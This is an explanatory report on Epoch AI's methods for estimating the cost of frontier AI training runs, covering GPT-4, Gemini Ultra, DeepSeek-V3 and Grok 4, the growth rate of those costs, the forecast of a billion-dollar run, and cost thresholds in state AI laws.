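# Epoch AI's measurements of rising frontier training costs and what they imply

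## How Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run

The training cost of an AI model is what its developer spends on the computing that turns an untrained neural network into a working system. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, begins as a large set of numbers, called parameters, with arbitrary values. During training, thousands of specialized chips process huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the parameters step by step until the model predicts the data well. Developers first test designs at a smaller scale, and some of their attempts fail. The final training run is the single run that produces the released model.

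A frontier training run needs chips, servers to hold them, a network and electricity. The chips are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia or, at Google, TPUs, which Google designs for itself. Each chip sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and short links to neighbouring chips. The chips have to keep exchanging results, so costly cables and switches also join the servers into one cluster. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, roughly 21 trillion trillion for GPT-4. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so a run's chip-hours are its number of chips times its length in hours.

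### Why outsiders have to estimate

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, or even the figures needed to estimate it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong (2023) argued that OpenAI kept the design closed because rivals could replicate it, not for safety.

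Disclosure has not improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes the most capable models as now the least transparent, with training duration among the missing details. Even among 41 releases whose parameters anyone can download, Islam and Zaman (2026) found in *What Carries Forward?* only two whose documentation met the standard for disclosing the compute of the final run. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail to count.

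Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, used its public databases of AI models and hardware to estimate training costs that developers had not published. The team behind Stanford's AI Index collaborated on the study, and the AI Index funded it with a grant. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) started from 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had a compute estimate and were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. From these it selected the frontier models, defined as those that ranked among the top ten in training compute when they were released. It also drew on 142 historical prices for 24 types of chip. It found that the cost of a frontier training run had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

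The February 2025 revision of the study covers 41 frontier models and reports 90% intervals. Cottier and colleagues' first version and their web summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), cover 45 models and report slightly different intervals at the 95% level.

### The preferred method, step by step

Cottier and colleagues prefer to estimate a training run's cost as the share of the hardware's value used up during the run (the amortized cost) plus the cost of energy. Counting the full price of the chips would overstate the cost, because the developer still owns them when the run ends, while counting only electricity would badly understate it. They also calculate rental-price, purchase and development costs. Epoch AI still uses the amortized method to fill the cost column of its model database, though it has enough information to do so for only 225 of 3,731 models.

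Epoch AI first works out how many chip-hours a run used. If the developer has published the number of chips and the length of the run, the researchers multiply the two. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills gaps in its data, gives the example of 128 TPU units running for two days, which makes 256 chip-days. Otherwise, the researchers can divide the training compute, the total number of operations in the run, by the speed the chips achieved. In large runs, that speed is typically 30 to 50% of the top speed the manufacturer publishes. Training compute may itself be an estimate. For most language models, it is about six operations per parameter for each piece of text the model reads. When the size of the model is secret, Epoch AI may infer compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

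The next step is to estimate the price of each chip, installed. For a GPU, Cottier and colleagues started with the earliest price they could find. To add the chip's share of the server, they compared the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers with the price of eight loose GPUs. The server cost 1.54 times as much for one generation of chip, 1.69 times for another and 1.66 times for the A100, the chip used to train GPT-4. For every other chip they used an average of about 1.64. For the network, they used an estimate, based on an Nvidia reference design, that the cables and switches between servers make up 19% of a cluster's cost. Dividing by the remaining 81% multiplies the price by about 1.23. Together, the two factors roughly double the price of the chip.

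The hardware then loses value as technology improves, and the researchers based the rate of loss on an earlier Epoch AI analysis. That analysis found that the amount of computation a dollar buys in GPUs grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^0.14, or about 1.38. If a dollar buys 1.38 times as much computing next year, a chip bought today should then be worth about 72% of its price. Epoch AI has since estimated the growth at 1.35 times a year, with a range from 1.25 to 1.47, which is close enough to leave the costs almost unchanged.

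In symbols, the value of one chip at the start of the run is

V = P ÷ 10^(r × t)

and the hardware cost of the run is

C ≈ V × (H ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

P is the installed price of a chip, including its share of the server and network. The letter t is the number of years from when buyers could first get the chip to the start of the run, and r is the rate of 0.14. H is the run's chip-hours, which are divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, to get chip-years. Multiplying r by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.303, converts it from a rate in powers of ten to a continuous rate of about 0.32. Using a chip for a whole year would therefore cost the run about 32% of the chip's value when the run starts.

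The second formula uses a straight line to approximate the curve along which value falls during the run. Cottier and colleagues accepted this because they could establish chip-hours more often, and more reliably, than the number of chips and the length of the run separately. The error is small. Over a full year, the straight line gives a loss of 32% and the curve would give 28%, and most runs are much shorter.

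Lowering r to 0.10 reduced the cost estimates by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. The changes are modest because faster depreciation lowers the chips' value at the start of the run but uses up a larger share of that value during the run, and these two effects partly cancel.

The last item is the cost of energy. To estimate how much energy a run used, the researchers multiplied chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the fraction of that power it draws in practice (75% for GPUs, 43% for TPUs), and an allowance for cooling and power distribution. The allowance is 10% in the data centers of the largest cloud companies and 25% elsewhere. They then multiplied the result by the average American industrial electricity price for the year.

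### GPT-4 as an example

The following illustrative arithmetic applies the formula to published inputs to show where the study's figure of $40 million for GPT-4 comes from.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of all the hardware | the study's estimate | $800 million |
| Share of value left after 1.75 years | 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) | 57% |
| Value when the run began | 57% of $800 million | about $455 million |
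| Share used up in 95 days | (95 ÷ 365) × 0.14 × 2.303 | about 8% |
| Hardware cost of the run | 8.4% of $455 million | about $38 million |

The estimate then adds the cost of energy, which averages 9% of the total across all the frontier models. At that share, GPT-4's run would cost about $42 million, which rounds to the published figure.

*Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists 25,000 A100 chips for GPT-4. The study uses a 2020 price of $15,000 per A100, which the server and network factors raise to about $31,000. At that price, 25,000 chips cost about $770 million, in line with the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues report. The 1.75 years run from the chips' arrival to the start of training. The A100 came out in May 2020, and the researchers allow 90 days for a new GPU to reach its buyers, which gives August 2020. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022,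 so a 95-day run would have started in May 2022.

The 95 days come from Epoch AI's database of training times. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives 90 to 100 days, but it took the duration from the same database, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. Using 90 or 100 days instead would change the hardware cost by only about $2 million.

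Nobody outside OpenAI can check the basic facts about GPT-4's training run. Epoch AI bases its compute estimate on secondhand reporting about the hardware and the duration, and labels it "speculative", the lowest of its three grades of confidence. If 25,000 chips ran for 95 days, or 57 million chip-hours, the estimated compute implies that they ran at about 33% of their top speed, which is within the usual range. The figures are therefore consistent, but because the compute estimate rests on the same reports as the chip count, this is little evidence that they are correct.

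The 57% figure may also be too low. The researchers calculate it from the date the A100 reached the market, because they do not know when OpenAI bought its chips. In their price list, a new A100 cost $12,500 in 2022, 83% of the 2020 price. If the cluster was fairly new when the run began, 83% may be more accurate, and the hardware cost would be about $56 million.

### Pricing a chip that Google had not sold

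Google rented out TPUs through its cloud service but had not sold any in the period the study covers, so there was no purchase price to look up for the chips behind Google's models. Cottier and colleagues made one guess that they considered too low and another that they considered too high, and took a middle value.

The low guess is a manufacturing cost. The researchers estimated that a cluster of Nvidia's H100 chips costs $8,665 per chip to make, including servers. They scaled this down to the TPU's speed and adjusted it for the date, since the same performance cost more to build in earlier years. For the TPU v4, the 2021 chip on which Google trained Gemini Ultra, this gave $3,570, or about $2,200 without the server's share. The figure understates Google's cost because it doesn't account for research and development, the smaller production volume, or the expense of designing the chip with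 the chip company Broadcom.

For the high guess, Epoch AI estimated what a GPU of equal performance would have sold for by interpolating between Nvidia's prices, which gave about $12,100. That price includes Nvidia's markup, which Google does not pay on its own chips.

The middle value is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two guesses. It is about 2.3 times the low guess, and the high guess is about 2.3 times the mean, which makes it a natural choice when the guesses differ by a multiple. This gives $5,176 for the TPU v4 and a little over $5,000 for each of the three earlier generations. The researchers then follow the same steps as for a GPU, with the same server and network factors, although they report substantial uncertainty about whether the network factor fits Google's clusters. On these assumptions, an installed TPU v4 costs about $10,400, a third of the figure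 for an A100.

### What the total contains, and how wrong it may be

On average, Cottier and colleagues attribute 44% of the amortized cost to the AI chips, 29% to the rest of the server, 17% to the network between servers and 9% to energy. The first three shares follow almost directly from the factors of 1.64 and 1.23, so they don't measure what developers paid. The factor of 1.64 rests on three comparisons of server and chip prices, and the factor of 1.23 on one reference design. Only the energy share varies much for reasons specific to each model.

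The estimate covers the data center's servers and network but not its building, its cooling plant, or the people who run and maintain it. It also excludes the cost of acquiring training data, interest on any loan taken out to buy the chips, and research staff, who are counted under development cost. All of these omissions make the estimate lower than the full cost of a run. The researchers had better reason to leave out broken chips, because Nvidia's warranty covers defects. In addition, on the 384-GPU cluster that trained the open model BLOOM, one or two chips failed in an average week. Even if every failure had been permanent, the chips would have lasted 3.7 years on average.

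The researchers measured the uncertainty in a single estimate by giving each input a plausible range and running a simulation that drew values from those ranges and combined them. The 90% range is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for a model trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for one trained on TPUs. Most of the uncertainty comes from chip-hours, which may be off by a factor of three, and from the price of the chip, which may be off by a factor of two for GPUs and four for TPUs. For GPT-4, the range is $12 million to $160 million. For Gemini Ultra, estimated at $30 million, it is $6 million to $150 million, so the method cannot establish which run cost more.

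Few developers have published both what they used and what they paid, so Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against actual spending in only two cases. BLOOM had a grant of about 3 million euros for the whole project, and its final run took 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of around $1.2 million. The amortized estimate was $0.8 million or $0.9 million (the paper gives both figures). For OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, the developers' logbook records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, while the estimate was $0.7 million. Both estimates are too low, as expected given the missing expenses, but the differences fall within the stated error range. Two models are a small sample, and the hourly rate in Meta's logbook is approximate.

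## Why GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra have several price tags

Published figures for the cost of GPT-4 range from $40 million to $800 million, and those for Google's Gemini Ultra from $30 million to $191 million. Little of this spread comes from disagreement about the training runs. In April 2024, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put GPT-4 at $78 million and Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Weeks later, Cottier and colleagues put them at $40 million and $30 million. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI led the research behind both sets of figures, but the method of counting costs changed between them.

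| Way of counting | Question it answers | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | What did the run use up? | $40 million | $30 million |
| Rental-price cost | What would an outsider pay for the same chip-hours? | $78 million | $191 million |
| Purchase cost | How much capital does it take to own the cluster? | $800 million | not stated |
| Development cost | What did the whole project take? | $90 million for hardware, before energy and staff | not stated |

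### The case for each count

Cottier and colleagues recommend using the amortized cost for frontier models wherever the data allow, because the companies that build these models usually own their hardware or rent it on private terms. However, no one is billed this amount directly. It has to be estimated as a share of the total spent on hardware, and the estimate depends on an assumption about how fast chips lose value.

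A university or start-up with no chips of its own has to pay the rental price. To estimate it, the researchers multiplied chip-hours by the hourly price at the cloud provider the developer would most likely have used (Microsoft Azure for OpenAI, Google Cloud for Google). By default they used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, because they found from providers' quotes that real prices can be well below the published ones. The rental price also covers costs that the amortized estimate omits, such as the building, its staff, idle machines and the provider's profit. On average, rental estimates are about twice as high as amortized ones. If GPT-4's training run took 57 million chip-hours, its rental estimate of $78 million works out to about $1.40 an hour, compared with 70 cents for the amortized estimate.

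Someone has to buy the cluster before a training run can begin. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortized cost. The purchase cost is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether it can afford its own frontier cluster, or for an investor asking how much money is at risk. It is also the least uncertain of the estimates, because calculating it doesn't require the length of the run or a depreciation rate. For GPUs, the 90% range is half to twice the estimate. But the purchase cost is far too high as the price of a single model, because the same chips are later used for other work.

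The argument for counting development cost is that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4 without the experiments that settled its design and the people who ran them. In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues studied, hardware made up 47 to 64% of development cost. If $90 million was a similar share for GPT-4, the total was roughly $140 million to $190 million. This figure comes closest to the full cost of producing such a model, but the evidence for it is the weakest, and the researchers do not yet recommend it as the default.

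OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but he did not elaborate. According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he was answering a question at an MIT event about speculation that it had cost $100 million. BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) reports that he spoke to the event by video call in April 2023.

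Altman's remark fits a development cost of $140 million to $190 million well. It could also describe the final run alone, if OpenAI paid more for it than the rental estimate. The amortized estimate has a 90% range that reaches $160 million, so the remark doesn't rule that estimate out either. At most, it suggests that OpenAI's management doesn't mean $40 million when it talks about the cost of GPT-4.

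### Why the gap is sixfold for Gemini Ultra

At rental prices, Gemini Ultra cost 2.4 times as much to train as GPT-4. That is close to the ratio of their training compute, which Stanford HAI gives as 50 trillion trillion operations for Gemini Ultra and about 21 trillion trillion for GPT-4. By amortized cost, Gemini Ultra was cheaper than GPT-4, despite using more than twice the compute.

The main reason is the price of the chip. GPT-4's amortized cost starts from what Nvidia charged for an A100, including Nvidia's profit. Gemini Ultra's starts from about $5,200 for a TPU v4, the study's estimate of what the chip cost Google. A GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100. The rental price is what Google charges its cloud customers, so the gap between Gemini Ultra's amortized and rental costs includes a margin on the chip as well as the usual difference between owning and renting.

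By a rough calculation, if Google had paid the GPU price, the hardware cost would have been 2.3 times as high and the amortized total a little under $70 million. The rental figure would then be a little under three times the amortized one, instead of more than six times. Google's cheap chips therefore account for most of the difference between the two models. The rest is small compared with the uncertainty in the amortized estimate, which may be off by a factor of five for a model trained on TPUs.

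Both figures for Gemini Ultra can be right, because Google may have used up about $30 million of its own hardware and energy on a training run that would have cost a customer $191 million on rented hardware. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) kept the rental method and gave $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Gemini Ultra.

### Checks against two known bills

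The amortized method underestimated the cost of both OPT-175B and BLOOM, while the rental method underestimated OPT-175B and overestimated BLOOM. Meta's logbook implies that OPT-175B cost $1.98 million. The rental estimate of $1.5 million is 25% below that, and the amortized estimate is 65% below it. BLOOM's inferred cost is about $1.2 million, compared with a rental estimate of $2 million.

Neither figure is exact. Cottier and colleagues suggest that Meta's cluster may have cost more per hour than its number of GPUs implies. The BLOOM figure is based on the assumption that spending was proportional to energy use. According to BLOOM's own web page, the whole project was equivalent to $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing, and the final run's 37% share of that would be $0.7 million to $1.9 million. The amortized estimate falls within that range, and the rental estimate is slightly above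 it.

### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated development costs for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Each component's share of the cost depends heavily on whether staff pay includes equity (company stock).

| Component | Share of development cost with equity | Share without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
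| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The researchers estimated staff costs from the number of contributors each developer listed. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the project (range 5% to 80%). They assumed that a full-time employee costs $330,000 a year, including equity (range $210,000 to $690,000). Using the central values, GPT-4's 284 contributors are equivalent to about 57 full-time staff, who would cost about $19 million a year.

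Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, which the researchers consider unusually high. Google listed 941 contributors, and the study may overcount their labor even though it assumes that 428 of them gave only about 1% of their time. Google's low chip costs also raise the share of every other item, including staff.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their finances when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which allows a rough comparison. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Staff made up 25% and 28% of these totals, slightly below the study's range. But both companies mainly rented their computing. If the amortized cost of that computing were half the rental cost, the staff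 shares would be about 40% and 44%, well within the range. The staff figures also include employees who do no research, so the shares for research staff alone are lower.

The study's assumption about experiments looks weaker. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2, so that the final run takes between 25 and 83% of the total. They had little to go on:

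- Smaller versions of GPT-3 account for at least 14% of that project's compute.
- Smaller versions of BLOOM account for about 63%.
- The developers of OPT-175B put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- One estimate for Meta's AI computing as a whole has one unit of experimentation for every two of training.

The upper limit of 4 is a judgment that a project might need several large experiments before its final run.

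*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) compares the cost of final runs with what three companies spent on computing for research and development. Final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, so total spending was about 10, 8 and 4.4 times the cost of the final runs. All three multiples are above the study's range, though MiniMax's only slightly.

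These figures cover whole companies, not single projects. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final runs of released models. The rest went to basic research, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) and other work that may have served several models or none. A company could therefore spend ten times the cost of its final runs on research computing, even if a single project used only twice the compute of its final run.

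Denain and Wu add that they measured dollars, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. This does not fully justify the earlier assumption. Cottier and colleagues based their factor partly on counts of operations but used it to scale up chip-hours, which cost the same whether the chip is idle or busy. If experiments waste chip-hours, a factor based on operations is too low for estimating cost.

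The company figures are also uncertain. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the MiniMax and Z.ai runs from the models' compute, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 video model alone may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, although this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on them. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, and MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's does not.

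The estimated hardware cost of the GPT-4 project depends heavily on the choice of factor. The study's median of 2.2 gives about $90 million, while a factor of 10, as at OpenAI in 2024, gives nearly $400 million. The higher figure is too much to attribute to one model if most of OpenAI's research spending served other purposes, but it is a better guide to what a company must spend to keep producing frontier models.

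### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which it described as comparable to the leading closed models, and said that training it cost $5.576 million. That is far less than Altman's $100 million, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the cost of training a frontier model had collapsed.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists what DeepSeek counted in its training cost. The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that the result excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. Because the result is based on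 a rental price, it also leaves out the capital needed to buy the cluster's 2,048 chips.

Critics argued that salaries, capital spending and research made DeepSeek's actual development cost significantly higher than $5.6 million, according to Stanford HAI, which links to a news report that put the company's hardware spending as high as $500 million. They were not disputing the chip-hours, which *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked using standard formulas that relate a model's size and data to its compute. The formulas give about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The same calculation gives a cost of only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes cheaper computing.

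DeepSeek-V3's cost is best compared with other rental-price estimates. GPT-4 cost $78 million, 14 times as much as V3. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in the same year as V3, cost $170 million, about 30 times as much as V3. DeepSeek's final run was therefore cheap by any consistent count, but its price doesn't show how much a newcomer would need to spend to develop such a model.

The price of the main run also leaves out much of the work around it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, cites DeepSeek's number as an example of the usual practice. It uses elapsed time as its main measure but also gives a cost of $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. For one stage of tuning, the developers trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours, on 256 GPUs each, then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and choosing a final version. Another stage, whose runs took about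 18 hours, stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable.

### Cost thresholds in law

The choice of method has legal consequences when a law uses training cost to decide which models it covers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models, set a threshold of $100 million. Gemini Ultra would exceed that threshold under the $191 million estimate but fall far below it under the $30 million one. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the text archived by AGORA, avoids this ambiguity by defining the cost as the price of the computing at average cloud rates when training starts, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

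By that method, Gemini Ultra passes the cost test, but the bill would still not have covered it because a newly trained model also had to use more than 10^26 operations, and Gemini Ultra used about half that number. GPT-4 fails both tests. Its rental estimate of $78 million assumes the discount for a three-year commitment, but a developer that used undiscounted prices could arrive at a higher figure. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

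New York began with cost thresholds and then dropped them. The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. It defined a large developer as one that had spent at least $5 million on computing for one frontier model and at least $100 million in total. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act instead covers developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The threshold of 10^26 operations remains, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date.

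Lawmakers made the change to match SB 53, the law California passed after the veto, not because training costs are hard to define. But the New York test now uses revenue, which companies already report in their accounts, so it no longer depends on how anyone prices a chip-hour.

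## The growth rate and the billion-dollar forecast

The choice between amortized costs and rental prices can change the estimated cost of training a single model severalfold, but it hardly affects the estimated growth rate. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year using amortized costs and 2.5 using rental prices.

Epoch AI estimated these rates by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's cost, plotted against its release date. A cost that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives the growth rate. For the amortized costs of 41 models, the slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Ten to the power of 0.38 is about 2.4, so costs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and doubled roughly every nine months.

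The fit has an R-squared of 0.58, so release date accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Costs still vary widely among models released in the same year. In Epoch AI's current table, the 2017 entries range from $4,000 for MoE-Multi, a language model, to $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. The line therefore describes the group fairly well but predicts the cost of any one model poorly.

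### How well the rate holds up

The rental-price result, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.1, is only a partly independent check, because both methods start from the same chip-hours and an error in those would affect both.

Cottier and colleagues also varied the depreciation rate, from 0.10 orders of magnitude a year up to an extreme of 0.3, and the assumed dates of buying the chips and starting the run. None of this changed the growth rate noticeably, since these assumptions mostly raise or lower all the costs together. Taking the top three, five or twenty models by compute instead of the top ten also gave similar rates. Choosing models by how far they stood above the general trend in compute gave slower growth, but the researchers discounted this method because it left out many of the earlier models.

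Without the models trained on Google's TPUs, whose prices had to be guessed, the growth rate rose to about 3 times a year (3.0 in the paper's table, 2.9 in its text) and the R-squared rose to 0.77. But excluding these models also cut the sample from 41 to 22 and removed much of Google's work. The higher rate probably describes companies that buy their chips from Nvidia better than it describes the whole frontier.

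*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI clusters grew by a factor of 1.9 a year from 2019 to 2025. It gives two reasons why this is slower than the factor of 2.4 for training costs: training runs were getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and research staff were taking a growing share of costs. The second reason cannot be right, because the 2.4 figure excludes staff. The first is enough to explain the gap, since 1.9 times 1.4 is about 2.7.

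### Epoch AI's other growth rates

Epoch AI has published both faster and slower rates. Its *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1 times, across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Most of those systems were far from the frontier. For 25 large-scale systems since late 2015, the rate was 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (interval 0.1 to 0.4), or 1.6 times. The later study's rate of 0.38 is just inside that interval.

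The 2023 report attributed the slow growth among large systems mainly to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were so expensive for their time that later models looked modest by comparison. The data also stopped in mid-2022, before GPT-4. Even so, the report concluded that spending on the largest runs was growing more slowly than spending on notable systems in general, and expected that growth to slow further. The fitted line for large systems reached only $80 million by 2030, with an interval up to $700 million. The author's best guess, which relied partly on intuition, was much higher, at $380 million for the most expensive run in 2025, and turned out to be close.

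The fastest and most recent estimate is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, which shows training costs growing 3.5x per year. The dashboard doesn't list the models or years this figure covers. The period may be the same as for its estimate of training compute for frontier language models, which has grown 5x per year since 2020.

The 3.5 may be derived from growth in compute and chip performance per dollar rather than from a line fitted to costs. Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in compute by 1.49, the dashboard's figure for the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, gives about 3.4. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, did the same kind of calculation in an interview with Fortune (2024). He said compute was growing 4 times a year and efficiency 1.3 times, so costs were roughly tripling. Weeks later, the institute's study put cost growth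 at 2.4 times a year.

The shortcut gives too high an answer if the chips used for training improve faster than the general rate. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that their rate of hardware improvement leaves out one-time gains from less precise number formats, which let a chip do more operations per second. Developers adopted those formats during the period the study covers.

The growth rate also depends on the starting date. In Epoch AI's cost table, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, cost $4 million in December 2019, and GPT-3 cost $2 million in May 2020. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $500 million. Costs grew 2.4 times a year from OpenAI Five to Grok 4, and 2.9 times a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. Starting five months later and counting only language models is enough to produce most of the difference between the study's rate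 and its rate without TPUs. The table's page still gives 2.4 as the current growth rate, so Epoch AI now publishes both numbers.

### When the trend reaches a billion dollars

Cottier and colleagues based the forecast on GPT-4, the most expensive model in their data, rather than extending the fitted line. They started from its cost of $40 million in March 2023 and applied the growth rate of 2.4 times per year. At that rate, the 25-fold increase to $1 billion takes 3.7 years, until November 2026, which they rounded to the start of 2027.

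The same arithmetic with other inputs shows how loosely the data pin down the date.

| Starting cost | Growth per year | Reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, $40 million | 2.4 | November 2026 |
| GPT-4, $40 million | 2.0 (low end of interval) | November 2027 |
| GPT-4, $40 million | 2.9 (high end of interval) | March 2026 |
| GPT-4, $40 million | 3.5 (current dashboard) | October 2025 |
| GPT-4, $78 million (rental price) | 2.5 | December 2025 |
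| GPT-4, $12 million (low end of estimate) | 2.4 | April 2028 |
| GPT-4, $160 million (high end of estimate) | 2.4 | April 2025 |

The uncertainty about GPT-4's cost shifts the forecast date of the billion-dollar training run by three years, more than the uncertainty about the growth rate does. The researchers said the run could come sooner because their figures might be too low.

For the first year or so, the forecast looked too high. The first model in Epoch AI's table to cost more than GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at $50 million in July 2024. On the trend from GPT-4, the most expensive run would have cost about $130 million by then.

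Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, 1.6 times the roughly $305 million that the trend predicted for July 2025. If frontier training costs grow from Grok 4's level by a factor of 2.4 a year, they will reach a billion dollars in May 2026.

### How solid the Grok 4 figure is

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for about 102 days. It estimated the cost in two ways. The first multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The second added the value the hardware lost during the run to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Both methods gave $490 million.

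The agreement supports the estimated price of an H100-hour but not the number of hours, because both methods use the same number. Epoch AI estimated that number from known details of how xAI trained its previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how much the company had scaled up since. Much of this depends on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Given the study's usual error range for models trained on GPUs, Grok 4 could have cost from roughly $150 million to $2 billion, so it may have been the first billion-dollar training run.

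Whether Grok 4 outpaced the trend also depends on whether one uses amortized or rental costs. GPT-4's rental estimate was about twice its amortized one, but Grok 4's two estimates are equal. The rental trend, starting at $78 million and growing 2.5 times a year, would have reached about $650 million by July 2025, and Grok 4's estimate is a quarter below that. With this much uncertainty, a single model can show that costs kept growing at roughly the old rate, but not that their growth sped up.

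### Amodei's earlier date

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected a billion-dollar training run much sooner than the trend implies. Fortune reported that in August 2023 he suggested models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024, and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model". In a podcast interview in April 2024, he again said developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Cottier and colleagues took this to mean an amortized cost.

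No known training run from 2024 came close to costing a billion dollars. The most expensive 2024 model in Epoch AI's table is Llama 3.1-405B at $50 million, followed by xAI's Grok-2 at $30 million. The table doesn't include OpenAI's final training runs for that year, but Denain and Wu estimate that they cost roughly $500 million combined. That estimate covers models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, so if it is right, none of them cost a billion dollars on its own.

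Someone may have spent the money on a model that failed or came out later. According to press reports that Epoch AI relies on, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, many times what the released models account for. Amodei may also have meant a broader cost. GPT-4's hardware had already cost an estimated $800 million to buy, so a billion dollars would have been an ordinary price for a frontier cluster in 2024. But the billion-dollar forecast was too early if it referred to the cost used up by a final training run, and the $10 billion suggested for 2025 was about 20 times the estimate for Grok 4.

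### What is known about the runs of 2026

Epoch AI's cost table has no figure for any model released since Grok 4, including GPT-6, Gemini 4, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

One reason for the gap is that a newer model doesn't always use more compute in its final training run. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI had found it could gain more from the later stages of training, and market pressure left little time to scale them up. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

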